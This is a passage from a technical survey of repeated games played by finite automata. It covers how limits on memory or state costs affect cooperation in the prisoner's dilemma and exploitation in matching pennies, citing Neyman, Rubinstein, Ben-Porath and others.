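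The coin toss before the game also works only if the players cannot see each other's moves. An opponent who sees one round of constant heads can win every later round, so matching pennies is a much harder problem when the automata observe each other.

### Is the lack of an equilibrium trade?

The title of Li and Deng's paper refers to the no-trade theorem, under which rational traders with the same prior beliefs will not trade on private information alone, because an offer reveals information that makes the other side unwilling to accept. Li and Deng equate this stable outcome with a Nash equilibrium, and interpret the lack of an equilibrium as continual adjustment, which they call trade. On this reading, they warn that trading in markets could stop if AI agents with slightly different computing power always used all of it.

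The model contains no goods, prices or exchange. Its players choose their sequences once, at the start, so it does not describe adjustment either. The theorems show that, for any pair of sequences, some player would want to switch. They do not show what the players would do next, or that either would agree to a deal. In matching pennies, the players have nothing to gain from a deal, because one player's win is always the other's loss.

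A market can also be in equilibrium while people trade. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) sets up an auction with 11 buyers and 11 sellers, all of them language models. Each buyer has a highest acceptable price and each seller a lowest, and these limits range from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents. At a price of $2.00, six buyers are willing to buy and six sellers to sell, so the competitive equilibrium is six trades per round. Competitive equilibrium is a different concept from Nash equilibrium. The agents trade because they value the good differently, and the no-trade theorem does not rule out such trades. AI agents in a real market could also value goods differently, and would then have reasons to trade whatever the lengths of their blocks.

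## Repeated games when the number of states is limited

Two automata that see each other's moves can sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma if the game never ends. Players with unlimited memory cannot do so if they know which round is the last. Suppose that the game lasts $T$ rounds. In round $T$, defecting earns a player 1 more whatever the other does, and the other has no later round in which to respond, so both defect. Nothing they do in round $T-1$ can then affect round $T$, so they defect in round $T-1$ as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This argument, called backward induction, assumes that a player can recognise the last round, which an automaton with too few states cannot do.

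### Counting to the last round

Suppose that a player faces tit for tat for $T$ rounds. Each defection raises the player's payoff by 1 in that round but makes tit for tat defect in the next, which lowers that round's payoff by 3. A player who defects $d$ times before the last round therefore gets $2T - 2d$ in total, plus 1 if they also defect in the last round, when tit for tat can no longer retaliate. The only way to get more than the $2T$ from constant cooperation is to cooperate in the first $T-1$ rounds and defect in the last.

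Cooperating with tit for tat until the last round and then defecting takes $T$ states. Tit for tat cooperates throughout, so the player's machine receives the same input in every round. If the machine returned to a cooperating state, it would repeat the same cooperating states forever and never defect. It therefore needs $T-1$ different cooperating states and one that defects. If both players have at least two states but fewer than $T$, neither can do better against tit for tat than by playing it too, so both playing tit for tat is an equilibrium. The University of Illinois lecture slides *Rationality and Complexity* give the same range.

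In a prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds, a player needs seven bits of memory to cooperate until the end and then defect, because six bits allow only 64 states. Tit for tat is an equilibrium if each player has between one and six bits. With no memory, a player can only always cooperate or always defect, and both players defect. In a game of a million rounds, a player needs only 20 bits to defect at the end.

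Limiting one player's memory can be enough to sustain cooperation in almost every round. Suppose that player 1 has six bits of memory and player 2 has unlimited memory. Player 1 plays tit for tat. Player 2 does the same for 99 rounds, then defects in round 100. Player 2 gets 201, the most that anyone can get against tit for tat, and player 1 gets 197. Player 1 would do better to defect in round 99, round 100 or both, after cooperating in all the earlier rounds, but this takes at least 99 states, and six bits allow only 64.

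Once both players have $T$ states, no pure-strategy equilibrium includes any cooperation. If a pair of machines does cooperate, let $t$ be the last round in which either player does so. That player could use $t$ states to play the same moves up to round $t-1$ and defect from round $t$ on. This earns 1 more in round $t$ and loses nothing later, because the other player was going to defect in all the remaining rounds. The deviation works because the player knows in advance which moves to play, so cooperation can survive with this many states only if the players choose their machines at random.

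### Filling the spare memory

In *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*, Neyman showed that random choice can sustain near-cooperation even when players have more than enough states to count the rounds. According to Neyman's later survey, for every whole number $k$, some equilibrium gives each player an average payoff within $1/k$ of full cooperation if the number of rounds $T$ is large enough and both machines have between $T^{1/k}$ and $T^k$ states. Measured in bits, each player's memory can be anywhere from $1/k$ to $k$ times what is needed to count the rounds. For $k = 10$ and a million rounds, this range is 2 to 199 bits, and each player would average at least 1.9 per round if a million rounds is long enough, which the theorem does not guarantee.

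Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (1994), in *On complexity as bounded rationality*, extended the result to much larger machines. Their proof gives the players something to remember, so that they have no memory left for counting. The Illinois slides describe the steps:

1. In the first $d$ rounds, each player plays a list of $d$ moves, its "business card", chosen at random.
2. In the next $d$ rounds, the players even out the differences in score that the cards caused. A player will choose a card at random only if no card pays better than another.
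3. The players cooperate for many rounds.
4. Each player plays a combination of the two cards. For example, it cooperates at the places where the cards agree and defects where they differ. The players then return to step 3.

If a player departs from the plan or gets the combination wrong, the other player defects for the rest of the game. Both players produce the same combined list, so in step 4 they always make the same move and neither takes advantage of the other. Combining the cards also prevents a player from making the list easy to remember. If the other player's card is random, the combined list is random too, whatever the player's own card contains.

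Suppose that the game has a million rounds and each player has 30 bits. The cards have 20 moves, and the players recite the combination once every 1,000 rounds. Remembering it takes 20 bits, and the other ten keep the player's place within the 1,000 rounds. The player always knows when the next recital is due but not how many there have been, so it cannot tell the last one from the others. Counting the recitals would take another ten bits. A player who freed them by forgetting ten of the 20 moves would have a chance of 1 in 1,024 of passing each recital. The recitals themselves are cheap. Each player gets 1 instead of 2 on average during 20 rounds in every 1,000, which lowers the average payoff to about 1.98. (A proof also has to rule out cleverer ways of saving memory, which this example does not attempt.)

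We can use the same picture to see how much memory the players can have before the method fails. A move is a choice between two actions, so it carries at most one bit, and filling $N$ bits of spare memory takes about $N$ rounds. These rounds are a small part of the game if $N$ is small compared with $T$, even if $N$ is far more than the $\log_2 T$ bits needed to count to $T$. The number of states may therefore grow faster than any power of $T$, as long as it is subexponential, which means that its logarithm becomes negligible compared with $T$.

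Neyman later showed in *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (1998) that only one of the two machines has to satisfy this condition. The other player's memory can be unlimited, as in the example with six bits. The theorem also covers outcomes other than cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, equilibria can come close to any of the average payoffs that the folk theorem allows in infinitely repeated games.

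Other economists have looked for more efficient messages. In *Communication and Automata*, Urbano and Hernandez (2001) construct an equilibrium in which the players first communicate, using the smallest sufficient set of messages, and then coordinate. In *Codification schemes and finite automata*, Hernandez and Urbano (2008) use coding theory to improve Neyman's bounds on the size of the machines.

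This mechanism is hard to believe as an explanation of why anyone cooperates. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* objects that it works by exhausting the machine with a complicated pattern, which collapses if there is any noise. In the example above, a player who misreads one move of the other's card will recite a different combination, and the two will then defect for almost all of the million rounds. The slides by Yue and Mengrui, *On Complexity as Bounded Rationality*, also call the result fragile, because a player with a larger automaton could earn more. The theorems are better evidence against backward induction than for any particular way of cooperating, because they show that the conclusion "always defect" depends on far more memory than is needed to count the rounds.

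Limiting the length of a player's program leads to a similar condition. Chen and colleagues cite a 2005 result by Lacôte that cooperation can last in a finitely repeated game if and only if the shortest program for one player's strategy has substantially fewer bits than the game has rounds.

### When the limit has no effect

A player can carry out any strategy for a $T$-round game with two actions if it has a separate state for every series of moves the opponent may have made. There is one such series before round 1, two before round 2, four before round 3 and so on, which makes

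$$1 + 2 + 4 + \cdots + 2^{T-1} = 2^T - 1$$

states. This is just under $T$ bits, so 100 bits are enough for any strategy in a game of 100 rounds. If both players have that much, the limit excludes nothing and they defect in every round. Neyman states the general version. In any game, a number of states that grows exponentially in $T$ at a high enough rate gives the same equilibria as no limit at all.

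| Memory of each player | Equilibria of the 100-round game |
|---|---|
| None | Both always defect |
| 1 to 6 bits | Tit for tat against itself is one |
| 7 to 99 bits | Any cooperation requires a random choice of machines |
| 100 bits or more | Both always defect |

The theorems about long games suggest that near-cooperation is possible in the lower part of the third row, but they don't give a figure for where that part ends in a game this short.

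The weaker player must also have something to gain from cooperation. In a game that Neyman uses as a counterexample, player 1 chooses the row and player 2 the column.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Bottom | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

If the players always chose Top and Right, they would get 1 and 3. But if player 2 has at least $2^T$ states, the only equilibrium payoffs are 1 and 1, however small player 1's machine is. Player 1 can guarantee itself 1 by choosing Bottom and can never get more, so it will not risk a 0. Player 2 can count the rounds and would switch to Left in the last round in which player 1 chose Top, so player 1 never chooses Top. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, the player with six bits accepts −1 in the last round because it got 2 in each of the previous 99.

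### Matching pennies between unequal machines

In the early 1950s, engineers played noughts and crosses on the SEAC, an early American computer. The mathematician Alan Hoffman wondered what game theorists would say about a fair game that becomes unfair because the players' programs limit them. Neyman heard this from Hoffman in 1983 and posed the problem for repeated zero-sum games, asking how much larger a machine has to be to take advantage of a smaller one.

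Each player knows the other's number of states and chooses a deterministic automaton at random before the game. The value of the game is the long-run average payoff that player 1 can guarantee and that player 2 can prevent player 1 from exceeding. Matching pennies played once has a value of 1/2.

Ben-Porath (1993), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, proved that the value of the repeated game approaches the value of the one-shot game as both machines grow, as long as the number of states in the larger machine is subexponential in the number $n$ in the smaller one. For example, a machine with $n^{10}$ states has ten times as much memory, measured in bits, as a machine with $n$ states, but gains no advantage from it in the limit.

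The smaller player's defence is to toss a coin $n$ times before the game, build the results into its machine, and repeat this list forever. Suppose player 2's machine, which has $m$ states, is in a given state when a pass through the list begins. The coin tosses are independent of the rules of player 2's machine, so the number of rounds that machine wins in the pass has the same distribution as the number of heads in $n$ fair tosses. The probability that it wins noticeably more than half the rounds is about $e^{-Cn}$, where the constant $C$ depends on what counts as noticeable.

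Player 2 could begin later passes in a better state, because it has seen the list before. But whatever it has learned has to be recorded in its state, and it has only $m$ of them. The probability that even one of the $m$ states does noticeably well against the list is at most

$$m \times e^{-Cn},$$

which tends to zero unless $m$ grows exponentially in $n$.

A player with 20 bits has $n = 2^{20}$ states, or about a million. By Hoeffding's inequality for coin tosses, the probability that an opponent starting a pass in a given state wins more than 51% of it is at most about $2^{-302}$. An opponent with 200 bits has $2^{200}$ possible starting states, so its chance of ever winning more than 51% of a pass is below $2^{-102}$.

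To gain a large advantage, the opponent needs on the order of a million bits. How much it gains for less is known exactly if player 1 ignores the opponent's moves, as the defence above does. Peretz (2013), in *Learning Cycle Length Through Finite Automata*, reports the formula, which goes back to a paper by Neyman from 2008. If player 1 may repeat any list of $n$ coins and player 2 has $2^{Rn}$ states, the share $\delta$ of rounds that player 2 loses is, for large $n$, the smaller solution of

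$$-\delta \log_2 \delta - (1-\delta)\log_2(1-\delta) = 1 - R.$$

| Rounds the opponent wins | Memory per coin in the list | Memory against $2^{20}$ coins |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.03 bits | about 30,000 bits |
| 75% | 0.19 bits | about 200,000 bits |
| 90% | 0.53 bits | about 560,000 bits |
| 99% | 0.92 bits | about 960,000 bits |
| 100% | 1 bit | about 1,050,000 bits |

The first steps take the least memory because the opponent can store a rough copy of the list. It uses a catalogue in which some entry matches any possible list in, for example, at least 75% of places, and stores only which entry is closest. Peretz's machine takes about $4n$ rounds, or roughly four million in this example, to settle into its winning pattern. It requires only an upper limit on the list's length in advance, not the exact length.

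### How a large enough machine wins every round

Player 1 might use a machine that reacts to the opponent instead of a fixed list of moves. Ben-Porath's method for beating every machine with $n$ states is to guess and check. As Makarov explains it, player 2 goes through all $n^{2n+1}2^n$ such machines in a fixed order, starting by assuming that it faces the first one and playing the winning reply. If player 2 loses a round, the guess must be wrong, so it moves on to the next machine and works out which state that machine would be in after the play so far. Eventually it reaches the right machine and never loses again. The method takes $n^{2n+2}2^n$ states, so player 2 needs about 43 million bits of memory against a player with 20 bits.

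Makarov reduces the number of states player 2 needs to $2^n$ times a polynomial in $n$. A player who wins every round doesn't need to know what the other machine would do after winning one, so player 2 only has to consider automata without input, and there are far fewer of those. But after a wrong guess, player 2 no longer knows which state the other machine is in. Makarov therefore includes many copies of each guess in a random order and proves that at least one order beats every machine with $n$ states. Against a player with 20 bits of memory, the polynomial factor adds only about 90 bits to the $2^{20}$ bits player 2 already needs.

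No method can do much better. Suppose player 1's machine cycles through a list of $n$ coins as long as it keeps losing. To win every round, player 2 needs a matching cycle for each possible list, leaving out lists that repeat a shorter block. Lists that differ only in their starting point need just one cycle between them. The cycles cannot share states, and together they have almost $2^n$ states.

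*Complexity and Effective Prediction* (Neyman and Spencer, 2008) extends the threshold to all two-player zero-sum games. The larger machine can predict the smaller one almost perfectly with about $a^k$ states, where $k$ is the number of states in the smaller machine and $a$ is the number of actions available to the player with fewer actions. For some payoffs, it cannot do so with significantly fewer states. A machine with $a^k$ states has $k \log_2 a$ bits of memory. With three actions each, as in rock, paper, scissors, this is at most 1.58 bits for each state of the smaller machine, or 1.66 million bits against a player with 20 bits of memory.

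The exponential gap depends on both players facing the same stage game in every round. In the Big Match, one correct prediction of "right" fixes the score at 1 forever, and the predicting player needs only a polynomially larger machine to guarantee that score against any deterministic machine of the smaller size. Neyman cites a 1989 thesis by Mor Amitai for this result.

### Where the smaller player keeps the coins

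A player with 20 bits of memory defends itself against larger machines with the random list that O'Connell and Stearns used as an example, but the number of states does not include the space needed to store that list. The two sides have roughly equal total storage, because the player has a million bits of program and its opponent has a million bits of working memory. Ben-Porath's theorem therefore does not show that a small device is safe from a large one. A player with 100 bits would need a list of $2^{100}$ coin flips to get the full benefit of the theorem, and no device could hold it.

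A real player would generate the coins from a seed with a short program. An opponent who knows the program but not the seed knows everything about the player's machine except its initial state. According to a result that Makarov describes as folklore, $n^2$ states are then enough for the opponent to win all but finitely many rounds. The opponent's machine contains $n$ copies of the player's machine, one for each possible starting state. It starts with the first copy and switches to another after each lost round, entering the state that fits the play so far.

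Against a player with 20 bits of memory, this takes 40 bits instead of a million. Makarov's calculations for machines with one to four states suggest that $n$ states may be enough, in which case the opponent would need no more memory than the player it beats.

Secrecy matters less for a player with the larger machine. Neyman shows that if $n$ is much larger than $m \log m$, one fixed list of $n$ actions guarantees nearly the one-shot value against every machine with $m$ states, even if the opponents know the list. If the opponents have 20 bits of memory, Hoeffding's inequality implies that some list of $2^{40}$ coin flips keeps every opponent's win rate below 51%. The player who repeats this list has 40 bits of working memory, but storing the list takes about 137 gigabytes.

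### Punishing players with less memory

Results about zero-sum games also matter for other games because they show how severely players can punish each other. In an infinitely repeated game between two automata, neither exponentially larger than the other, the equilibrium payoffs approach those of the folk theorem. Neyman and Spencer show that the minimum payoffs change if player 2's machine is large enough to predict player 1's. Player 1 can then be sure only of what it would get if player 2 saw its action before choosing, and player 2 can be sure of what it would get with that advantage. In the prisoner's dilemma, both minimums are still 0, because defecting is a best reply to defection whether or not a player sees the other's action first.

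With three players, memory can also let two of them coordinate against the third. Neyman gives an example in which player 3 gets 5 on average if players 1 and 2 choose their punishing actions independently, but only 4 if they match those actions. Players 1 and 2 have no private channel, so player 3 sees everything they do.

Suppose players 1 and 3 have 20 bits of memory each and player 2 has 50,000. Player 1 repeats a random list of 1,000 actions. Player 2 records the whole list during the first pass and matches it from then on. Player 3 sees the same actions but can retain almost none of them. This difference in memory between players 2 and 3 replaces the private channel.

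### Neyman's conjectures

In the survey, Neyman left open several questions about players who are neither clearly safe nor clearly beaten. One concerns a larger machine whose memory in bits is a fixed fraction of the smaller machine's number of states. Neyman conjectured that the game's value changes continuously with this fraction, except perhaps for one jump. Neyman and Spencer proved that there is no jump at the point where the larger machine can fully predict the smaller one. In matching pennies, that point is one bit for each of the smaller machine's states, and a player with slightly less memory than that still wins nearly every round. They left the rest of the conjecture open in 2008.

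Another question is how long it takes to exploit a limited player. Suppose player 1 has $m$ states, player 2 has no limit and the game lasts $T$ rounds. Neyman conjectured that the outcome changes when $m$ is around $T/\log T$. If $m is much larger, player 1 should get nearly the one-shot value, and if $m$ is much smaller, player 2 should be able to predict nearly all of player 1's moves.

Neyman and Spencer report that Neyman and Okada (2000) settled the part about small machines in *Two-person repeated games with finite automata*. For matching pennies, a short argument shows why the result holds. Player 2 keeps a list of all the machines with $m$ states that fit the play so far, and in each round it plays the winning reply to the coin that most of them would show. Whenever player 2 loses, it crosses off the machines that were wrong, which are at least half of the list. If player 1 has ten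 bits of memory, the list starts with $2^{21{,}504}$ machines, so player 2 can lose at most 21,504 rounds, or about 2% of a game of a million rounds.

Their result also settles a conjecture about bounded recall. With $n$ rounds of recall, a player has at most $4^n$ states in matching pennies, so an unlimited opponent can predict the player's moves nearly all the time if the game lasts much longer than $n \times 4^n$ rounds. But Neyman proved that the opponent has no advantage until the number of rounds reaches some exponential function of $n$.

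The part of the conjecture about larger machines was still open in 2008. If it is true, even a player with 1% as many states as there are rounds can avoid a significant disadvantage against an unlimited opponent in a long enough game. Proving it would also complete the description of equilibrium payoffs in long finite games when both players have more states than there are rounds.

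## Repeated games when each state has a price

A player limited only by a maximum number of states has no reason to use fewer, but in Rubinstein's model every state has a cost. This cost is infinitesimal, so players compare average payoffs first and count states only to break ties. A player would therefore add a million states for any gain in average payoff, however small.

Rubinstein calls a pair of machines a solution if, in every round, neither player could switch to a machine that earns a higher average payoff from then on, or the same average payoff with fewer states. A Nash equilibrium has to meet this condition only before round 1.

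### Why grim and tit for tat fail

When two players use grim, both cooperate forever and neither machine enters its defecting state. Either player can delete that state and still get 2 per round, with one state instead of two. But the machine can then no longer punish defection, so the opponent could defect forever and get 3 per round. The player who deletes the state ignores this danger, because the test for a Nash equilibrium holds the opponent's machine fixed. Two players of tit for tat can delete their defecting states in the same way.

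Rubinstein compares this to institutions and human abilities that decline when nobody uses them. Hubie Chen's *Bounded Rationality, Strategy Simplification, and Equilibrium* (2010) considers more careful players, who simplify a machine only if doing so gives the opponent no reason to deviate. Grim against grim is then an equilibrium, because deleting the defecting state would tempt the opponent to defect.

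Charging players for memory can also help cooperation. *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014) considers a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, in which later payoffs count for less. If the game is long enough, any positive charge for memory makes tit for tat an equilibrium, because the gain from defecting at the end is smaller than the charge for the memory needed to count the rounds. The machines in this model read the opponent's last move, so tit for tat needs only one state and a player cannot save memory by deleting a state.

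### What the cycle can look like

Rubinstein proves that in a solution, neither player's machine enters the same state twice within one pass through the cycle that play settles into.

Suppose that player 1's machine is in the same state in rounds 3 and 5 of a six-round cycle, and that neither player repeats a state any sooner. Player 2 could keep player 1's machine cycling through its states from rounds 3 and 4 by repeating its own moves from those rounds. It could do the same with the other four rounds. If either loop gave player 2 a higher average payoff than the whole cycle, player 2 would switch to it, so both loops must give the same average as the whole cycle. But player 2 needs only two states for the short loop, and its current machine has at least three. Its states in rounds 3, 4 and 5 all differ, because the cycle would have ended at round 5 if player 2 had also returned to its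 round-3 state. Player 2 could therefore get the same payoff with fewer states, so the pair of machines is not a solution.

Rubinstein also proves that the players always change actions at the same time. Suppose player 2 cooperates in two consecutive rounds, while player 1 cooperates in the first and defects in the second. Player 2 has a separate state for each round, but it could use a single cooperating state and leave it when player 1 defects. It doesn't have to count rounds because it can use player 1's change of action as the signal to move.

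In the prisoner's dilemma, the players' moves must therefore match in every round of a cycle or differ in every round. A cycle can combine mutual cooperation with mutual defection, or it can combine rounds in which only player 1 defects with rounds in which only player 2 does.

### Why cooperation drops out

Constant cooperation cannot be a solution. If both players always cooperate, each needs only one state, but two one-state cooperators are not in equilibrium because either would do better by defecting.

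A cycle that alternates between mutual cooperation and mutual defection also fails. It gives each player an average payoff of 1, and player 1 can do better by defecting in every round. Each machine has only a cooperating state and a defecting state, since a player would delete any state outside the cycle. If player 2's machine responds to the defection by moving to its defecting state, as it would have done anyway, player 1 alternates between 3 and 0, for an average of 1.5. If the machine stays in its cooperating state, player 1 gets 3 in every round.

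With longer cycles, a machine can punish a defection by jumping to another point in the cycle, but Rubinstein shows that this can't sustain mutual cooperation. The jump hurts the deviator only if it skips a stretch with an above-average payoff, so such a stretch must follow every round of mutual cooperation. We can end the stretch at its last round of mutual cooperation, because dropping the defections after it only raises the stretch's average. Another above-average stretch must then follow, and so on, until one ends at the same point in the cycle as an earlier one. The stretches between those two endpoints cover the cycle a whole number of times, so their average payoff must equal the cycle's, which is impossible if every stretch is above average.

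That leaves constant defection and cycles in which the players take turns exploiting each other. *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory* (Rubinstein, 2021) describes one machine that takes turns and another that cooperates after a show of strength.

| Machine | State | Action | Next state if the other plays C | Next state if the other plays D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take turns | take | D | give | take |
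| | give | C | take | take |
| Show off, then cooperate | show off | D | show off | cooperate |
| | cooperate | C | cooperate | show off |

If two players take turns and start in different states, each alternates between 3 and −1, for an average of 1. Against this machine, a player who always defects averages 0, and one who always cooperates averages 1/2. Each player therefore needs both states, and the pair of machines is a solution. The threat is to keep taking until the other player gives, which requires no extra state because the machine already needs its taking state.

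The turns need not be equal, as long as both players average more than 0. Together the players always get 2 per round, half of what they would get by cooperating.

### Showing the threat first

Rubinstein and Abreu (1988), in *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, consider players who choose their machines once, before the game. They allow any preferences under which a player prefers a higher payoff when machine size is the same, and a smaller machine when the payoff is the same.

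In equilibrium, the two machines must have the same number of states, because a best reply to a machine with $m$ states never needs more than $m$. In each of the opponent's states, the player's action determines both the payoff and the opponent's next state. The player gets the highest average payoff by reaching the best loop of these states and staying on it, and a best loop need not visit any state twice. The player therefore needs at most one state of its own for each opponent state on the way to the loop or on it.

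The players' actions must again correspond, so in the prisoner's dilemma all equilibrium payoffs lie on two lines, one from (0, 0) to (2, 2) and the other from (0, 2) to (2, 0). These lines are only a small part of the region of payoffs that the folk theorem allows.

Full cooperation is now possible because the players can use the threat at the start. If both use the second machine in the table, they defect in round 1 and cooperate from then on, for an average of 2. Against this machine, a player who always defects gets 0 and 3 alternately, averaging 1.5, and one who always cooperates gets −1. No one-state machine does as well, so this is an equilibrium. The equilibrium is not a solution in Rubinstein's sense, because each player would delete the "show off" state after round 1.

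Preferences of this general kind include a fixed price per state, which Muhammad and Joseph (2026), in *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs*, subtract from the average payoff. Suppose the players open with $N$ rounds of defection, using $N+1$ states, and that a wrong move sends a machine back to the start. A player who always defects against such a machine gets 3 once every $N+1$ rounds and pays for one state. At a price of $\lambda$ per state, cooperation is worth at least as much if

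$$2 - \lambda(N+1) \ge \frac{3}{N+1} - \lambda, \quad\text{or}\quad \lambda \le \frac{2N-1}{N(N+1)}.$$

The right-hand side is 1/2 for one or two opening defections and smaller for longer openings. Muhammad and Joseph prove that no other machines can sustain cooperation at a higher price. Above a price of 2, constant defection is the only equilibrium, and they conjecture that the same is true above 1/2. Any positive price also rules out some payoffs on the two lines, because it limits the size of the machines. At 0.01 per state, for example, no equilibrium machine has more than 301 states.

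### Choosing a machine at random

*Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium* (Hernández and Solan, 2014) shows that all payoffs above the folk theorem's minimums become equilibrium payoffs again if states have a small price and players can choose their machines at random. If players can't randomise and the price is sufficiently small, the equilibrium payoffs stay on the two lines.

Their example is a six-round block with one round of mutual defection, two of mutual cooperation and three in which player 1 cooperates and player 2 defects. Player 1's average payoff is 1/6 and player 2's is 13/6. (Their own payoffs are each 1 higher than the ones used here, which doesn't affect the argument.) This pair of averages is on neither line, because the block combines rounds in which the players make the same move with rounds in which they make different moves.

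The players first defect together for a long time, then alternate between long runs of cooperation and defection, and finally repeat the block. Hernández and Solan compare this to two strangers who exchange threats, make small talk and then get down to business. The alternating runs provide states that the players can reuse for the block, so deleting those states would disrupt the opening.

Some of these states must accept either move by the opponent, because player 1 expects cooperation in them during the small talk and defection during the block. An opponent who knew which states these were could choose the more profitable move each time and go unpunished. Each player therefore picks at random from many machines that play the same moves if nobody deviates but reuse different states. A wrong guess restarts the long punishment, and an opponent who wants to keep guessing needs enough states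 to get through it each time.

In one version that meets the conditions of the proof, each player chooses from 250 machines with just over a billion states each, and the punishment lasts a billion rounds. The proof then works for prices between about 12 and 41 trillionths per state. At a lower price, an opponent might find it worthwhile to search for the reused states, and at a higher price, a player might prefer a small machine. Nobody knows exactly which payoffs are possible if players randomise but care about the number of states only to break ties, as in Rubinstein's model.

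The construction works only for two players. With three, a player might need a different punishment for each of the others, and it is unclear how normal play could use all those states. Hernández and Solan call their automata "outrageously large" and mention about a million states for an approximation to within 0.01. But a million states take only 20 bits of memory, and the billion-state machines take 30.

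### A price per bit

A machine with binary tape cells stores memory in whole bits, so deleting a state saves nothing unless it frees a bit. Nobody appears to have published a theorem about a price per bit, but some consequences follow directly from the reduction.

| Play that both players repeat | States without a threat | Bits | States with a threat | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
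| C, D | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| C, C, D | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| C 1,022 times, then D | 1,023 | 10 | 1,024 | 10 |

Suppose the players care first about average payoff and then about bits, and both repeat C, C, D, for an average of 4/3. Each machine has three states for the cycle and a fourth in which it defects forever if the opponent departs from the cycle. Deleting the fourth state saves no bits, because three states also take two bits. One bit is not enough to produce the cycle, because a two-state machine would have only one cooperating state, and that state cannot respond to the same input by cooperating the first time and defecting the second. Any machine that departs from the cycle averages at most 0. The pair therefore meets Rubinstein's condition in every round, even though his theorem rules out this cycle when players count states.

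In the last row of the table, the players cooperate in 1,022 of 1,023 rounds and earn an average of just over 1.998. Counting to 1,023 takes ten bits, which leave room for one more state, so the threat needs no extra bits. If the players subtract a price per bit from their payoffs, this remains an equilibrium up to a price of about 0.2. The best alternative is to defect forever, which takes no bits but earns 0 on average.

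Constant cooperation still isn't a solution if players use Moore machines. Cooperating every round takes no memory, so players have no reason to keep the one bit they need for the threat to punish defection. If they instead defect together once every 1,023 rounds, they need memory to count the rounds, and that memory also has room for the threat.

This threat needs no extra memory only because memory is rounded up to whole bits. If complexity were measured by the exact logarithm of the number of states, Rubinstein's results would not change, since his players only compare which machine has fewer states. A computer that plays several games at once can also avoid much of the rounding. Five three-state machines have $3^5 = 243$ joint states, which fit in eight bits. Adding a threat state to each machine gives $4^5 = 1{,}024$ joint states, which take ten bits, so the five threats together add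 two bits.

If a player can read the opponent's last move without storing it, a threat may need no memory. Tit for tat then takes zero bits, if the player treats the missing move before round 1 as cooperation. Two such players cooperate forever. Neither can use less memory, and no machine can get an average payoff above 2 against tit for tat, so constant cooperation is a solution. Rubinstein's result against cooperation therefore depends on using Moore machines, which need two states to copy the last move.

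The closest published idea is Chen's alternative measure of complexity. It counts all states except "threat states", which a machine never leaves once it enters them. Grim then counts as one state, however the player stores it.

### Which price fits which player

A price per bit is more realistic for a program whose main cost is working memory. In Hernández and Solan's example, which better suits a price per state, an employer trains a salesperson, and longer training lets the salesperson handle more situations. But the employer is paying for the salesperson to learn rules, which take up space in the program, rather than to keep track of the present state.

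Rubinstein's 2021 survey describes an automaton as an abstract account of how a person decides what to do, not as a physical machine. On that reading, the penalty for memory need not be counted in whole bits, but there is also no obvious reason for every state to carry the same penalty.

In the original paper, Rubinstein called the number of states a "very naive" measure of complexity and wrote that the right measure depends on what the machines represent. He also thought that a trade-off between payoff and complexity would be more natural than using complexity only to break ties. His model accounts for the complexity of operating a rule, but not the difficulty of finding the best one.

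Another of his reservations was that the number of states does not reflect how complicated the transitions are. Muhammad and Joseph report that Banks and Sundaram included transitions in their measure in 1990, and found that equilibrium play then consists of a Nash equilibrium of the stage game in every round. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means constant defection. If the opponent makes the same move every time a machine is in a given state, the machine never uses its transition for the other move. A player trying to limit transitions would delete it, and the machine could no longer respond to a deviation. Under this measure, neither taking turns nor showing off before cooperating is an equilibrium, although both are when players count only states.

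## What the number of states leaves out

An automaton changes state in a single step, however much computing the player has to do. For example, two players might each store a 1,000-digit number and add 1 to it after every round. One cooperates if the number's first digit is below 5, and the other if the number has an even number of prime factors. Their automata have the same $10^{1000}$ states and the same transitions, and differ only in the action they take in each state. But the first player only has to read one digit, while the second has to factor a 1,000-digit number, which nobody knows how to do in practice for most numbers of that length.

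The number of states also doesn't measure the work of choosing a machine. An equilibrium requires best replies, and a best reply can be very hard to find even when it is a small machine.

### Best replies to a known automaton

If a player knows the opponent's automaton and the game never ends, finding a best reply means finding the most profitable loop through the opponent's states. Against the machine that punishes a defection for three rounds, for example, the best loop is the one in which both players keep cooperating. A standard graph theory method finds the best loop in roughly as many steps as the number of states times the number of arrows between them. For a machine with 1,024 states and 2,048 arrows, that is about two million steps.

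Gilboa showed in *The Complexity of Computing Best-Response Automata in Repeated Games* (1988) that finding a best-response automaton takes polynomial time for any fixed number of players, but is "difficult" if the number of players can grow. The player has to consider the combined states of all the opponents. Ten opponents with ten states each have 100 states in total, but ten billion joint states.

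Replying to an opponent who chooses an automaton at random is also harder. If the opponent is equally likely to play tit for tat or always cooperate, the player can defect once to find out which. If the opponent retaliates, the player returns to cooperation and averages 2. Otherwise, the player keeps defecting and averages 3. If grim replaces tit for tat, the same test is riskier, because a single defection against grim reduces the long-run average to 0. The player should then defect only if the probability of grim is below 1/3.

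With 20 possible automata of ten states each, the player may have to consider up to $10^{20}$ combinations of states. Ben-Porath (1990), in *The complexity of computing a best response automaton in repeated games*, showed that finding a best reply to a random choice of automata is not polynomial, and neither is checking whether a given automaton is a best reply. Both problems become polynomial if the player knows in advance how many automata the opponent may be choosing from, for example because the opponent's machine has a maximum size. But a limit of 1,024 states still allows up to $2^{21{,}504}$ tables, a fixed number but far too many to search.

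Near-cooperative equilibria in long finite games and a small machine's defence in matching pennies both rely on random choices among enormous numbers of machines. The theorems show that these equilibria exist, but not that players could find them.

### Passwords

A player who doesn't know the opponent's automaton may need a very long time to learn how to play against it. Fortnow and Whang, in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, describe a machine for the prisoner's dilemma that defects until the other player has made a particular series of $L$ moves, which serves as a password. It then cooperates for as long as the other player defects. A player who has seen the machine's table can play the password, defect forever and average 3 per round, but any other player has to guess. Whatever strategy the guesser uses, some password of length $L$ does not occur in the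 first $2^L$ rounds. A machine with 64 states, or six bits of memory, can have a password of 63 moves, which may take more than $9 \times 10^{18}$ rounds to find.

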